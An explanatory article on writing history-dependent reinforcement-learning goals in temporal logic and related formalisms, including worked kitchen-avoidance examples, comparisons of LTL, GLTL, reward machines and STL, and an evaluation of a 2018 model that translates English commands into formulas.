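# History-dependent goals for reinforcement learning: translating instructions into temporal logic, and what can go wrong

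## Background: tasks that depend on what happened earlier

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent, which may control a robot or a character in a simulated world, tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of them. In the standard form, each reward depends only on the agent's current situation and the action it takes.

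Many everyday instructions do not have that form. Gopalan, Arumugam and colleagues, in *Sequence-to-Sequence Language Grounding of Non-Markovian Task Specifications*, give the example of telling a wheeled robot to "go to the living room but avoid the kitchen", so that it does not scuff the floor. Whether a robot in the living room has obeyed depends on the route it took, which cannot be determined from its current position. One line of research handles such instructions by writing them in a formal language for sequences of events, usually linear temporal logic, and computing the agent's reward from the formula.

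### Decision processes and Markov rewards

The usual mathematical model of the agent's world is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state (or a probability distribution over starting states), and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. It also has a reward function r and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For a household robot, a state might record position and battery charge, and an action might be "roll forward". A policy π is the agent's rule of behaviour: for each state, it gives the probability of choosing each action. The agent's aim is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted return,

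J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where rₜ is the reward at step t. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now.

"Markov" means that the past matters only through the present state. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action. *DeepDFA* (2026), a paper on combining temporal logic with neural networks, notes that a decision process can be non-Markovian in its rewards, its transitions, or both. A task like the kitchen order, where only the rewards are non-Markovian, is called a non-Markovian task. The robot's wheels respond the same way whatever rooms it has passed through, but whether the run counts as a success depends on those rooms.

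A designer can penalise the robot for every step in the kitchen and reward it for reaching the living room. Both are Markov rewards, and their total depends on the route. This often works well enough, but *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example in which it cannot work. The agent chooses once between two actions. Action a₁ leads through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. Action a₂ leads safely to the goal with probability 1 − p, but with probability p the agent enters a bad state and stays there forever. The designer wants the agent to maximise its chance of reaching the goal without ever entering a bad state. That chance is zero for a₁ and 1 − p for a₂, so a₂ is the right choice for every p below 1.

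Suppose the designer tries to make the agent prefer a₂ with a reward function that gives +1 at the goal and −r for each step in a bad state, with γ = 0.8. Counting from the step after the choice, a₁ is worth 0.8 − r. Action a₂ is worth 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr, because a penalty of r at every step forever adds up to r/(1 − 0.8) = 5r. If p = 0.1, a₂ is worth more than a₁ when r exceeds 0.16. If p = 0.3, no penalty is large enough, since each increase in r lowers the value of a₂ one and a half times as much as that of a₁. A negative penalty would work, but it would reward the agent for bumping into things. The method fails because a sum of Markov rewards counts visits to bad states, while the designer cared only about whether there were any.

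One bit of memory, recording whether the agent has touched a bad state yet, fixes this problem. The agent receives the +1 only if it has not touched one. The expected reward is then 0 for a₁ and 0.8(1 − p) for a₂, which gives the right preference whatever the slip probability.

The agent may also need memory to choose its actions, not just to receive the right reward. In *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) use the task of visiting a red zone at some point and eventually staying in a yellow one for good. From the same spot, the agent should head for red if it has not been there and for yellow if it has. A policy based only on the current state cannot do both. The common remedy is to add memory to the state, usually with a task automaton, a small finite-state machine that tracks progress.

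### Propositions, traces and linear temporal logic

Formal task descriptions are built from atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about the current state, such as "the robot is in the kitchen". The labelling function L is the detector that maps each state to the set of propositions true in it. Whoever designs L has to decide, for instance, whether a robot with one wheel over the threshold is in the kitchen. Many papers assume a working detector, including *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026).

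As the agent moves through states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the labelling function L turns its path into the trace L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂), …. Suppose the only propositions are k, for "in the kitchen", and l, for "in the living room". A robot that starts in the hall, crosses the kitchen and arrives in the living room produces the trace ∅, {k}, {l}. The first label is the empty set because neither proposition is true in the hall. The trace omits everything else about the states, such as battery charge and speed, so a formula over k and l cannot depend on them.

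Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a logic for describing traces. Its formulas come from a short grammar:

φ ::= true | p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

Here p is any atomic proposition, ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". "Or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) are defined from these in the usual way. The temporal operators F and G are also abbreviations, with F φ standing for true U φ and G φ for ¬F ¬φ ("φ never fails"). Many papers write □, ◇ and ○ for G, F and X.

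| Operator | Meaning | Household example |
|---|---|---|
| G φ | φ holds at every step from now on | "Keep the front door locked": G locked |
| F φ | φ holds now or at some later step | "Take the bins out at some point": F bins_out |
| X φ | φ holds at the next step | "Have the lamp on at the next step": X lamp_on |
| φ U ψ | ψ holds at some step, and φ holds at every step before it | "Keep the oven on until the bread is done": oven_on U bread_done |

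A trace satisfies φ U ψ exactly when there is some step j ≥ 0 such that ψ holds from j and φ holds from every step before j. This means ψ must eventually hold, so a trace in which the oven stays on forever but the bread is never done violates oven_on U bread_done. If ψ holds at the start, the formula is true even if φ never holds. The formula also places no demand on φ after step j. Most people who say "keep the oven on until the bread is done" also expect somebody to turn it off, but oven_on U bread_done does not require that.

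Once the task is written as a formula, the agent can look for the policy with the highest satisfaction probability instead of the highest return. A policy's satisfaction probability is the probability that a run under that policy produces a trace that satisfies the formula. In the example of Littman and colleagues, the formula is ¬b U g, where b is a bad state and g is the goal, and the satisfaction probabilities are 0 and 1 − p, the values the designer had in mind.

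LTL was originally defined over infinite traces, but a robot's run is finite. Every formula is decided by the last step of a finite trace, whereas no finite number of observations of an infinite trace can show that F l is false, because the robot might still reach the living room later, or that G ¬k is true, because k might still occur. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, contrast such infinite-horizon formulas with ones like p ∧ X p ("p now and at the next step"), which a fixed number of steps always decides.

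De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, also give several examples of formulas whose meaning changes on finite traces. At the last step of a finite trace, X φ is false whatever φ is, because there is no next step, so "the lamp is on next" and "the lamp is off next" are both false there. Nested operators can change meaning too. Suppose n means "in the nursery" and a robot has the task G F n. On an infinite trace, the robot must keep returning to the nursery forever, whereas F G n requires it to eventually stay there for good. On a finite trace, both formulas require only that the robot be in the nursery at the last step. A patrol robot could therefore idle in the hall all day, enter the nursery just before the run ends, and satisfy G F n. Formulas such as G(bell → F door), "whenever the bell rings, go to the door then or later", remain useful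 on finite traces.

### Three formulas for one sentence

Here are three candidate translations of "go to the living room but avoid the kitchen":

- A = F l ∧ G ¬k
- B = ¬k U l
- C = F l ∧ ¬G k

They use the same two propositions and look similar, but three short runs distinguish them. The runs are finite traces with steps numbered from 0, though the verdicts would be the same if the robot stayed in its last room forever.

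| Run | Trace | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, living room | ∅, {l} | true | true | true |
| Hall, kitchen, living room | ∅, {k}, {l} | false | false | true |
| Hall, living room, kitchen | ∅, {l}, {k} | false | true | true |

Formula A means "get to the living room at some point, and never be in the kitchen, before or after". All three runs include the living room, so F l is true in each, and A holds if G ¬k does. G ¬k requires k to be absent from every step, which is true only of the direct run.

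B means "stay out of the kitchen until you have reached the living room", so to check it we find the first step where l holds and look at the steps before it. In the direct run, l holds at step 1 and the robot was in the hall at step 0, so B is true. When the robot goes through the kitchen, l first holds at step 2 but k holds at step 1, so B is false. When the robot visits the kitchen last, l holds at step 1 with only the hall before it, so B is already true and the kitchen visit at step 2 makes no difference.

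C differs from A only in the order of two symbols, with ¬G k in place of G ¬k. G k means that the robot is in the kitchen at every step, so ¬G k means only that the robot is somewhere else at least once. This is already true because the robot is in the hall at step 0. Any robot that reaches the living room is also outside the kitchen at that moment (assuming the rooms do not overlap), so C is equivalent to F l. An agent trained on C could cross the kitchen on every run and still have a satisfaction probability of 1.

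C appears in published work. Gopalan and colleagues give ◇B ∧ ¬□R as the formula for "Go to the blue room but avoid the red room", and their other printed example of avoidance has the same form. They describe these tasks as explicitly avoiding a room, so they presumably meant □¬R.

Choosing between A and B is harder, because the English sentence allows both. Littman and colleagues use B's shape for tasks of avoiding something on the way to a goal, which is a natural reading of an order about a trip. But if the speaker wanted to protect the kitchen floor, A is closer to what they meant, because a visit after the living room scuffs the floor just as badly. Knowing the reason for the order might settle the choice. Neither formula works if the robot is already in the kitchen when the order comes. Both are then false from step 0, although any person would understand the order as "leave the kitchen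 and stay out".

### Where the idea came from, and the steps it involves

The logic came from the study of computer programs. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) wanted to prove things about programs such as operating systems, which are supposed to run indefinitely and so have no final answer to check. Pnueli reduced the correctness of such programs to two main notions. Invariance means that a property holds throughout the run, and eventuality means that one situation will eventually follow another. An operating system that eventually grants every request satisfies G(request → F grant). Pnueli also remarked that the general framework covers programs that drive robots, although all the paper's examples are ordinary software.

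In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove brought temporal logic to rewards in decision processes. Their example is a robot that should be rewarded for delivering coffee, but only if somebody has asked for it. They attached rewards to formulas in a past-looking version of LTL, because they thought an agent should be rewarded for what has actually happened, and gave each reward at every step where its formula was true of the history so far. Their algorithm then added just enough history to each state to turn the problem into an ordinary MDP, which standard methods could solve. They also noticed that "achieve the goal" can mean many things. A designer might give a reward at every step spent at the goal, only on the first arrival, or at every step after the first arrival, and these rewards encourage different behaviour.

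Later work combined this idea with spoken or written instructions. Getting from an instruction to a trained agent then takes several steps, not always in the same order. For example, *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) starts with a formal language and trains the detectors before any particular task is given.

1. Choose a formal language. LTL is the usual starting point; alternatives include geometric LTL (GLTL), whose operators expire at random, and reward machines, which are automata that pay rewards directly.
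2. Translate the sentence into a formula. For the kitchen order, this is where A, B or C gets written down.
3. Ground the propositions, so that k is true when the robot is in the kitchen and false when it is not.
4. Check the formula before spending any training time on it, for instance by trying it on short traces.
5. Turn the formula into a reward, typically by running a task automaton alongside the environment in what researchers call a product process.
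6. Train the agent, either on one fixed formula or on many, so that it can follow instructions it has not met before.

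## Choosing a formal language for the task

The formal language a designer picks determines which differences between runs can affect the agent's training. Numerical rewards express amounts well but words like "never" badly, and the reverse is true of temporal logic. Several languages fall between the two.

### Markov rewards

A Markov reward suits tasks in which a designer can express everything that matters in one unit. Littman and colleagues give time, money and energy as examples, and note that it is hard to put a dollar figure on scuffing a wall.

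Their two-action example shows what goes wrong without such a unit. With γ = 0.8 and a penalty of r per bad step, action a₂, which gets stuck in a bad state with probability p, is worth more than a₁, which always passes through one, only when

r(0.8 − 4p) > 0.64p.

The bracketed term shrinks as p grows and reaches zero at p = 0.2. The penalty needed therefore rises from 0.16 at p = 0.1 to about 3 at p = 0.19, and no positive penalty works at p = 0.2 or above. For a general discount factor γ, the cut-off is p = 1 − γ, so at γ = 0.99 no positive penalty works once the slip probability reaches 1%. The designer would need to know p before choosing r, but in reinforcement learning the transition probabilities are usually unknown.

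A designer who knew the map could still write a Markov reward that works, by penalising only the bad state on a₁'s path. The agent would then choose a₂ for every p below 1. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, make the general point that for any policy that picks one action in each state, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. But the designer must already know the right policy to write such a reward, and the reward may stop working if the layout changes.

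*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers tasks defined by a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of fixed-length runs, and proves that each kind includes tasks no Markov reward can express. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, which has four acceptable policies. A smaller example with two states and two actions shows why. The task is to choose each action in exactly one state, so two policies are acceptable. If a reward makes both of them optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state. Every combination of actions is therefore optimal, including the two unacceptable policies, which choose the same action in both states.

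Abel and colleagues found such tasks by random sampling. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Their algorithm finds a matching reward in polynomial time or reports that there is none, but it needs the environment's transition probabilities. They also proved that a task can have a matching reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them.

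*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that these results concern rewards that are Markov in the environment's own states. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) likewise treats them as a limit on one notation for goals. If we add memory to the state so that it also records the agent's first direction, a reward can penalise any departure from that direction. In LTL, with a proposition for the direction of each move, the grid task is G north ∨ G south ∨ G east ∨ G west.

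### LTL on infinite and finite traces

A trace either satisfies an LTL formula or violates it, with no degrees of violation, so once a run has violated ¬b U g, further steps in bad states make no difference. This is why the formula, which needs only one bit of memory, gives the right preference in the two-action example.

LTL on infinite traces suits tasks with no natural end, such as returning to the charging dock again and again (G F dock). For tasks that end, as most errands do, a designer can use finite-trace LTL, usually written LTLf, which *DeepDFA* recommends for finite-horizon goals and safety constraints. LTLf has the same syntax, but X φ is always false at the last step. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) therefore includes a second operator, the weak next N φ, defined as ¬X ¬φ, which is always true at the last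 step. If the only alarm in a run sounds at the last step, the run violates G(alarm → X door) but satisfies G(alarm → N door).

Every LTLf formula has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the trace and accepts or rejects it, but some automata have no equivalent LTLf formula. As *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) explains, LTLf has the power of first-order logic over finite traces, which is strictly less than that of regular expressions. For example, suppose a robot is told to leave a lamp as it found it, and each press of a button toggles the lamp. The robot must press the button an even number of times. A two-state automaton can check this, but no LTLf formula over the single proposition "press" can. Linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf) combines LTLf with regular expressions and has their full power, but it is often simpler to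 stay in LTLf and add a proposition for whether the lamp is on.

Yes-or-no propositions are also a clumsy way to represent data. *Do It for HER* (2026) specifies rewards in an extension of LTLf whose propositions can be first-order formulas, such as statements about numbers. A designer could then write "the battery holds twice the charge needed to get home" directly in the formula.

### Geometric LTL

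A single unsafe step violates the LTL formula G safe ("always safe"). Suppose a robot is in a safe room and has a probability ε of slipping out at each step. It satisfies G safe with probability 1 if ε is zero and with probability 0 if ε is positive, however small. No finite amount of experience can rule out a tiny positive ε, which is one reason LTL objectives are hard to learn.

Littman and colleagues designed GLTL to soften this. Each temporal operator carries a number μ, the probability that it expires at each step, so that on average it lasts 1/μ steps. (In one passage the paper uses μ for the probability of continuing, but its construction tables use the probability of expiring.)

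- F_μ φ is true if φ holds before the operator expires, and false otherwise.
- G_μ φ is false if φ fails before the operator expires, and true otherwise.
- φ U_μ ψ is true if ψ holds before the operator expires and φ holds at every step until then.

In the safe room, the probability of satisfying G_μ safe is μ/(μ + ε − με). With μ = 0.1, that is 0.99 when ε = 0.001 and 0.92 when ε = 0.01, so a small error in estimating ε now changes the probability only slightly.

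The paper tries GLTL on a 25-cell grid where the agent must reach red without touching blue, and then go to green:

(¬blue U_μ red) ∧ F_μ(red ∧ F_μ green).

Combining the formula's machine with the grid gives a decision process with 98 states. If blue cells form a partial wall, an agent following the best policy goes around the wall to reach red, then straight through it to green, because blue cells are forbidden only until the agent reaches red.

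GLTL gives up permanent guarantees and can favour speed over safety. An agent that maximises the probability of G_μ safe gains nothing by staying safe after the operator expires. It may also take a riskier route to finish before expiry. Suppose a safe route to the living room takes 100 steps, and a 10-step shortcut has a 30% chance of passing through the kitchen. Under ¬k U l, the agent takes the safe route, which succeeds with probability 1, compared with 0.7 for the shortcut. With μ = 0.01, the safe route finishes before the operator expires only about 37% of the time, while the shortcut succeeds about 63% of the time, so the agent takes the shortcut. At μ = 0.001, the safe route is again the better choice, with a success probability of about 0.90, compared with 0.69 for the shortcut.

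In the two-action example, GLTL ranks a₂ above a₁ for every p below 1, since a₁ always fails. (The paper's text names a₁ here, evidently by mistake.) In general, though, the designer needs some idea of the distances involved to choose μ, so GLTL is less independent of the environment than the paper's title suggests.

### Reward machines

A reward machine keeps the memory of an automaton and puts the numbers back. In the simple version defined by Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, it consists of

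- a finite set of machine states, with an initial state u₀ and possibly some terminal states;
- a transition function δᵤ(u, σ), which gives the next machine state when the machine is in state u and σ is the set of propositions now true;
- a reward function δᵣ(u, σ), which gives the number paid on that transition.

The running example for reward machines is a robot that must bring coffee to an office without stepping on the decorations. The machine stays in state u₀ until the robot gets coffee, then moves to u₁. The episode ends with a reward of 1 if the robot reaches the office while the machine is in u₁, and with a reward of 0 if it steps on a decoration in either state. The reward for entering the office depends on history, but it is Markov in the pair (s, u) of environment state and machine state.

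A reward machine with one state can express any Markov reward. Li, Klassen and colleagues note that reward machines with more states can also express LTLf and regular expressions, so they can handle the two-state lamp check. They can also assign different rewards to different kinds of success. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a mining task in which the reward for reaching the market is 1 with gold and 1.1 with platinum. The paper criticizes ordinary reward machines because they can output only fixed numbers and so cannot represent noisy rewards.

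A machine with finite memory also cannot count without limit. "Bring back as many cups as you took" needs a separate machine state for each possible number of cups, which is manageable for up to a dozen cups but impossible if there is no upper limit. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, build machines with richer memory that can count and handle conditions with parameters. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a stack instead.

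Infinite-trace LTL can still express something that reward machines cannot. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of specifying objectives. By their definition, one formalism covers another if it can reproduce every ranking of policies that the other can produce, in every environment. LTL and reward machines each failed to cover the other. A slight change to a policy changes its discounted return from a reward machine only slightly. G safe, however, ranks a policy that never leaves the safe room above every policy that leaves with some small probability per step, and ranks all of those leaky policies equally. A reward machine that gave the leaky policies equal scores would have to give the perfect policy the same score. (The comparison covers only policies that depend on the current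 state alone, but many of the results carry over to policies with memory.)

Reward machines are also more work to write than LTL formulas. A designer can add a condition to an LTL formula with one ∧, but adding the same condition to a reward machine may multiply its states. Automatic translation from LTLf avoids some of this work, and *RM-VLM* (2026) translates a written task description into a reward machine.

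### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) is for tasks with measurements and deadlines. Its basic conditions are inequalities on real-valued signals, such as "speed is at least 2", and its temporal operators carry time intervals. The formula φ U_[a,b] ψ holds at time t if ψ holds at some time t′ between t + a and t + b, and φ holds from t until t′. F_[a,b] and G_[a,b] follow from it as in LTL. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, give the example

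F_[0,1800](altitude > 3048.0 ∧ speed ≥ 102.89),

which requires an aircraft to be above 10,000 feet at a speed of at least 200 knots at some moment in the next half hour. The numbers are in metres, metres per second and seconds. A designer who forgets to convert the feet gets a valid formula for a different flight.

Signal temporal logic (STL) can describe signals in continuous time, as in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026). When time and states are discrete, Subramani and colleagues treat STL as equivalent to linear temporal logic (LTL). For example, F_[0,2] p, which means that p holds now or within the next two steps, can be written in LTL as p ∨ X p ∨ X X p, where X means "at the next step". Longer deadlines make this translation unwieldy, since a half-hour deadline with one step per second would need 1,800 nested X operators.

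STL also has a robustness degree, a number that measures how comfortably a run satisfies the formula or how badly it violates it. For a condition such as d > 0.3, the robustness is d − 0.3. "And" and G take the minimum, while "or" and F take the maximum. Suppose a robot must get within 0.5 metres of its dock in the next minute while staying more than 0.3 metres from a vase:

F_[0,60](dock < 0.5) ∧ G_[0,60](vase > 0.3).

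In three readings, the robot was 4, 2 and 0.2 metres from the dock, and 1, 0.35 and 0.8 metres from the vase. The first part of the formula has robustness 0.3, from the last reading. The second part has robustness 0.05, from the closest approach to the vase, so the whole formula also has robustness 0.05. If the robot had passed the vase at 0.25 metres, the robustness would have been −0.05, a violation by five centimetres.

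Robustness gives a learning agent more information than a yes or no, but taking the minimum of margins measured in different units can be arbitrary. In the aircraft formula, margins of 100 metres in altitude and 5 metres per second in speed give a robustness of 5, and gaining more height would not change it.

Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, object that STL requires deadlines. To teach a robot to put a beer in the fridge, a designer would have to set a time limit for each subtask, and if a limit is too tight for the hardware, the robot may fail to learn a task it could have done. Their alternative, truncated LTL, keeps STL's inequalities and robustness degree but makes deadlines optional. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) combines STL with reward machines instead.

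| Language | Main strength | Main limit | Choose it when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Amounts that add up | No memory of earlier steps | All costs and benefits share a unit |
| LTL | "Never" and "again and again" | Only true or false | The task has no natural end |
| LTLf | Goals and prohibitions within one run | Weaker than regular expressions | The task is an errand that ends |
| GLTL | Tolerates small estimation errors | Favours haste; μ needs tuning | Rare late failures are acceptable |
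| Reward machine | Stages with different payments | No unbounded counting | Partial or unequal success matters |
| STL | Deadlines, thresholds and margins | Needs sensible numbers and units | The task concerns physical measurements |

### Grades, trade-offs and risk

The instruction "The living room if possible, otherwise the hall, but not the kitchen" ranks three outcomes. A single LTL formula cannot express this ranking. Subramani and colleagues point out that a deterministic policy in a deterministic environment produces a single trace, which scores 0 or 1, so no formula can put three such policies in strict order. A reward machine can give the outcomes rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Attaching separate rewards to several formulas, as Bacchus and colleagues did in 1996, also works.

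Trade-offs between goals are harder to express. Somebody might want the robot to minimise its chance of entering the kitchen above all, and to consider speed only when choosing between equally safe policies. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can combine several reward functions only as a weighted sum. Under a weighted sum, a large enough saving in time outweighs a small enough increase in risk, but this person would not accept any increase in risk to save time. They also show that, except in degenerate cases, a Markov reward cannot express the goal of maximising the worst-performing objective, or of maximising one objective once another has reached a threshold.

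Memory doesn't generally solve this, because these preferences compare averages over many runs. Subramani and colleagues show that some strict-priority orderings cannot be represented by any single number per policy, so neither LTL nor reward machines can express them. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies a condition under which preferences need a two-component reward whose first component takes absolute priority. The paper finds that optimal policies for such rewards keep many of the convenient properties of optimal policies for ordinary rewards, but optimal policies under threshold constraints do not.

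Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. A cautious person might prefer a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average, 5.5. Economists model this with a utility function that flattens out as the total grows. Skalse and Abate prove that, for γ of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can apply such a curve to the returns of another reward across all possible runs; it can only rescale and shift them. Whether a gamble is worthwhile can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected, which a Markov reward does not track. A reward machine can help when the total is small and countable, for example by giving 1 for the first parcel delivered and 0.5 for the second. It cannot express "keep the chance of entering the kitchen below 1%, and below that I don't care", because averaging the scores of individual runs does not create such a threshold.

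Skalse and Abate also discuss instructions about what the agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". A robot that lets a door lock behind it has broken this rule even if it never tries to go back. Its trace may be identical to the trace of a robot whose door stayed unlocked, so no LTL formula over those propositions can distinguish them. Computation tree logic, which describes the branching futures open to the agent, can express many such conditions. For any one known environment, a designer could write an equivalent Markov reward by listing every state from which return is possible. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward works in all environments, except when the condition doesn't really depend on what is possible. They think such instructions would be especially useful for agents trained in simulation, because an imperfect simulator may understate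 how easily a risky state leads to an unsafe one.

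## Translating with a sequence-to-sequence model trained on paired sentences

Most people who give orders to a household robot cannot write temporal logic, so a program has to translate for them. Gopalan and colleagues describe several attempts from before 2018. Some accepted only a restricted "structured English", one needed a hand-written grammar, and another used off-the-shelf parsers that could not learn from new robot commands. Gopalan and colleagues instead treated the problem as machine translation from English to GLTL formulas, and trained a small neural network on pairs of sentences and formulas. The network learned all its English from fewer than 900 human-written commands in each of two simulated worlds, so its scores are now of historical interest.

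### One symbol at a time

A formula is a sequence of symbols. If every operator comes before its arguments, we can write F(green ∧ F blue), "enter the blue room via the green room", without parentheses as the five symbols F, ∧, green, F, blue. The model gives each possible sequence y₁, …, y_M a probability that depends on the sentence x:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_M | x, y₁, …, y_{M−1}).

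The network therefore only has to predict the next symbol, given the sentence and the symbols so far. But longer formulas are more likely to contain an error. If each symbol has a 98% chance of being right when the earlier ones are, a five-symbol formula is right about 90% of the time and a fifteen-symbol formula about 74% of the time.

The network has two recurrent parts, an encoder and a decoder. "Recurrent" means that each part processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward. The encoder goes through the sentence, turning word t into a vector eₜ of 50 numbers and updating a memory sₜ of 256 numbers. It does this with a gated recurrent unit:

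gₜ = tanh(W eₜ + U(rₜ ⊙ sₜ₋₁) + b)

sₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ sₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ gₜ

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, training sets the numbers in W, U and b, and gₜ is a candidate for the new memory. The unit also uses the current word and the old memory to compute two "gates", rₜ and zₜ, whose entries lie between 0 and 1. Where zₜ is close to 0, the unit keeps the old memory, and where it is close to 1, the unit replaces it with the candidate. In principle, this lets the network keep "avoid" in memory until it reaches the name of the room.

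The decoder generates the formula starting from the encoder's final memory. At each step it computes a probability for every symbol in its vocabulary, outputs the most probable one, and takes that symbol as its next input. This method, called greedy decoding, can miss the most probable formula because it never revises an earlier choice. Suppose F has probability 0.6 as the first symbol and ∧ has 0.4, but the most probable continuation has probability 0.5 after F and 0.9 after ∧. Greedy decoding picks F, although the most probable formula starts with ∧ (0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, against 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30).

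During training, the decoder received the correct previous symbol as input half the time and its own previous output the other half. Training it on its own output matters because the correct symbols are not available once it is in use.

In this basic design, everything the decoder knows about the sentence has to fit into one final memory. Attention relaxes that. The encoder also produces an output vector hⱼ for each word, and at step i the decoder receives a weighted sum of them,

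cᵢ = αᵢ₁h₁ + αᵢ₂h₂ + … + αᵢ_N h_N,

where the weights are positive and add up to 1. In the standard version, a small additional network computes the weights from the decoder's memory and the encoder's outputs. When the next symbol should be the room to avoid, most of the weight can go to the word "red".

Gopalan and colleagues also tried a variant they call encoder-agnostic attention, which computes the weights from only the decoder's memory and the previous symbol. It weights positions in the sentence without checking which words are there. They reasoned that English varies a great deal between training and use, while formulas draw on a few fixed symbols, so weights that depend only on the formula so far might work better when a command requires a new formula.

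### Captions for permitted and forbidden paths

The first world, Cleanup World, is a grid of coloured rooms with movable objects. Gopalan and colleagues showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, pictures of it with a green arrow marking a path the robot should take and a red arrow marking one it should not. The workers wrote a one-sentence instruction that would produce the right behaviour. For the second world, in which a robot scans a table and moves blocks into a bin, the workers watched short video clips instead.

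The workers tended to describe what the robot should do and leave out what it should avoid. A picture might stand for "go to the green room and avoid the yellow room" (F green ∧ G ¬yellow), and many workers would write something like "go to the green room through the blue room". Gopalan and colleagues call this curious and do not explain it, but the pictures probably encouraged it. Someone shown a good route and a bad one can distinguish them by naming the rooms on the good route, which is how people usually give directions.

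These captions were useless as training pairs because the formula contained a room that the sentence didn't mention. The researchers relabelled them by hand, giving each sentence a formula that matched its words, in this case F(blue ∧ F green). A robot that crosses the yellow room, then the blue one, and ends in the green one satisfies the new formula but violates the original. A robot that goes directly to the green room satisfies the original but violates the new one. Relabelling was the right choice for training a translator, but it removed the cases in which a person had a prohibition in mind and didn't state it.

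The researchers also discarded commands from workers who had clearly misunderstood the task. That left 501 navigation commands with 15 distinct formulas, and 345 block-moving commands with only 2. To the navigation set they added 356 navigation and object-moving commands from an earlier dataset, replacing its reward functions with GLTL formulas.

Finally, they expanded the data by swapping colours. For example, they turned "Move to the red room", paired with the formula F red, into three more pairs for blue, green and yellow. The expanded datasets had 3,382 navigation commands with 39 formulas and 745 block-moving commands with 5 formulas.

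### What the scores measure

Gopalan and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, splitting the data into five parts and testing on each after training on the other four. They counted a translation as correct only if the whole formula matched the label. The last row of the table comes from Gopalan's doctoral thesis, *Learning to Ground Natural Language Instructions to Plans* (2019). The thesis added GloVe vectors, which are word representations learned beforehand from which words occur together in ordinary text.

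| Model | Navigation, original | Navigation, expanded | Blocks, original | Blocks, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attention | 93.1% | 95.3% | 86.1% | 93.4% |
| Standard attention | 93.5% | 95.5% | 87.2% | 93.8% |
| Encoder-agnostic attention | 93.2% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 93.9% |
| Encoder-agnostic attention with GloVe | 93.3% | 93.3% | 84.5% | 92.3% |

Attention made almost no difference. Gopalan and colleagues suspect that the target vocabulary was too small for it to matter.

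The scores are also easier to achieve than they look, because there are so few formulas. In the original block-moving set, the model had to choose between "put every block in the bin" and "put every block except the red ones in the bin", so always giving the more common answer would score at least 50%. The navigation set required more, but a model could still do well by sorting sentences into a few dozen familiar categories, without learning how the parts of a sentence combine into a formula.

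Colour swapping raises another problem, because Gopalan and colleagues do not say whether they kept the four versions of a sentence together when they split the data. If they assigned commands to the five parts at random, each version had an 80% chance of being in the training data for any given test. A one-colour test command would then have had at least one of its three other versions in the training data about 99% of the time (1 − 0.2³). To translate such a command, the model would have needed only to recognise the sentence and change the colour.

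This makes the improvements hard to interpret, though it cannot explain the 93% on the original navigation data, which came before any swapping. On the block-moving task, accuracy rose by about seven points even though the number of formulas went from 2 to 5. The extra data may have taught the model something general about colours, or the test may have become easier. Keeping each family of twins in one part would have separated the two explanations.

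An exact match also shows only that the model reproduced the label, which may be wrong. If the training data contain the misplaced negation in the paper's printed "avoid" formulas, exact-match scoring counted outputs that repeated the error as correct.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments*, separate several abilities that a single accuracy figure can mix together. A model that is robust to paraphrase can handle "visit the bank" after seeing "go to the bank" in training. One that is robust to substitution can produce F shop after seeing the shop and the operator F only in other formulas. One that is robust to unseen formulas can produce a formula whose structure is new, regardless of the names in it. Ordinary cross-validation mostly tests paraphrase. Liu and colleagues credit the 2018 system with robustness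 to paraphrase and "limited robustness to substitutions".

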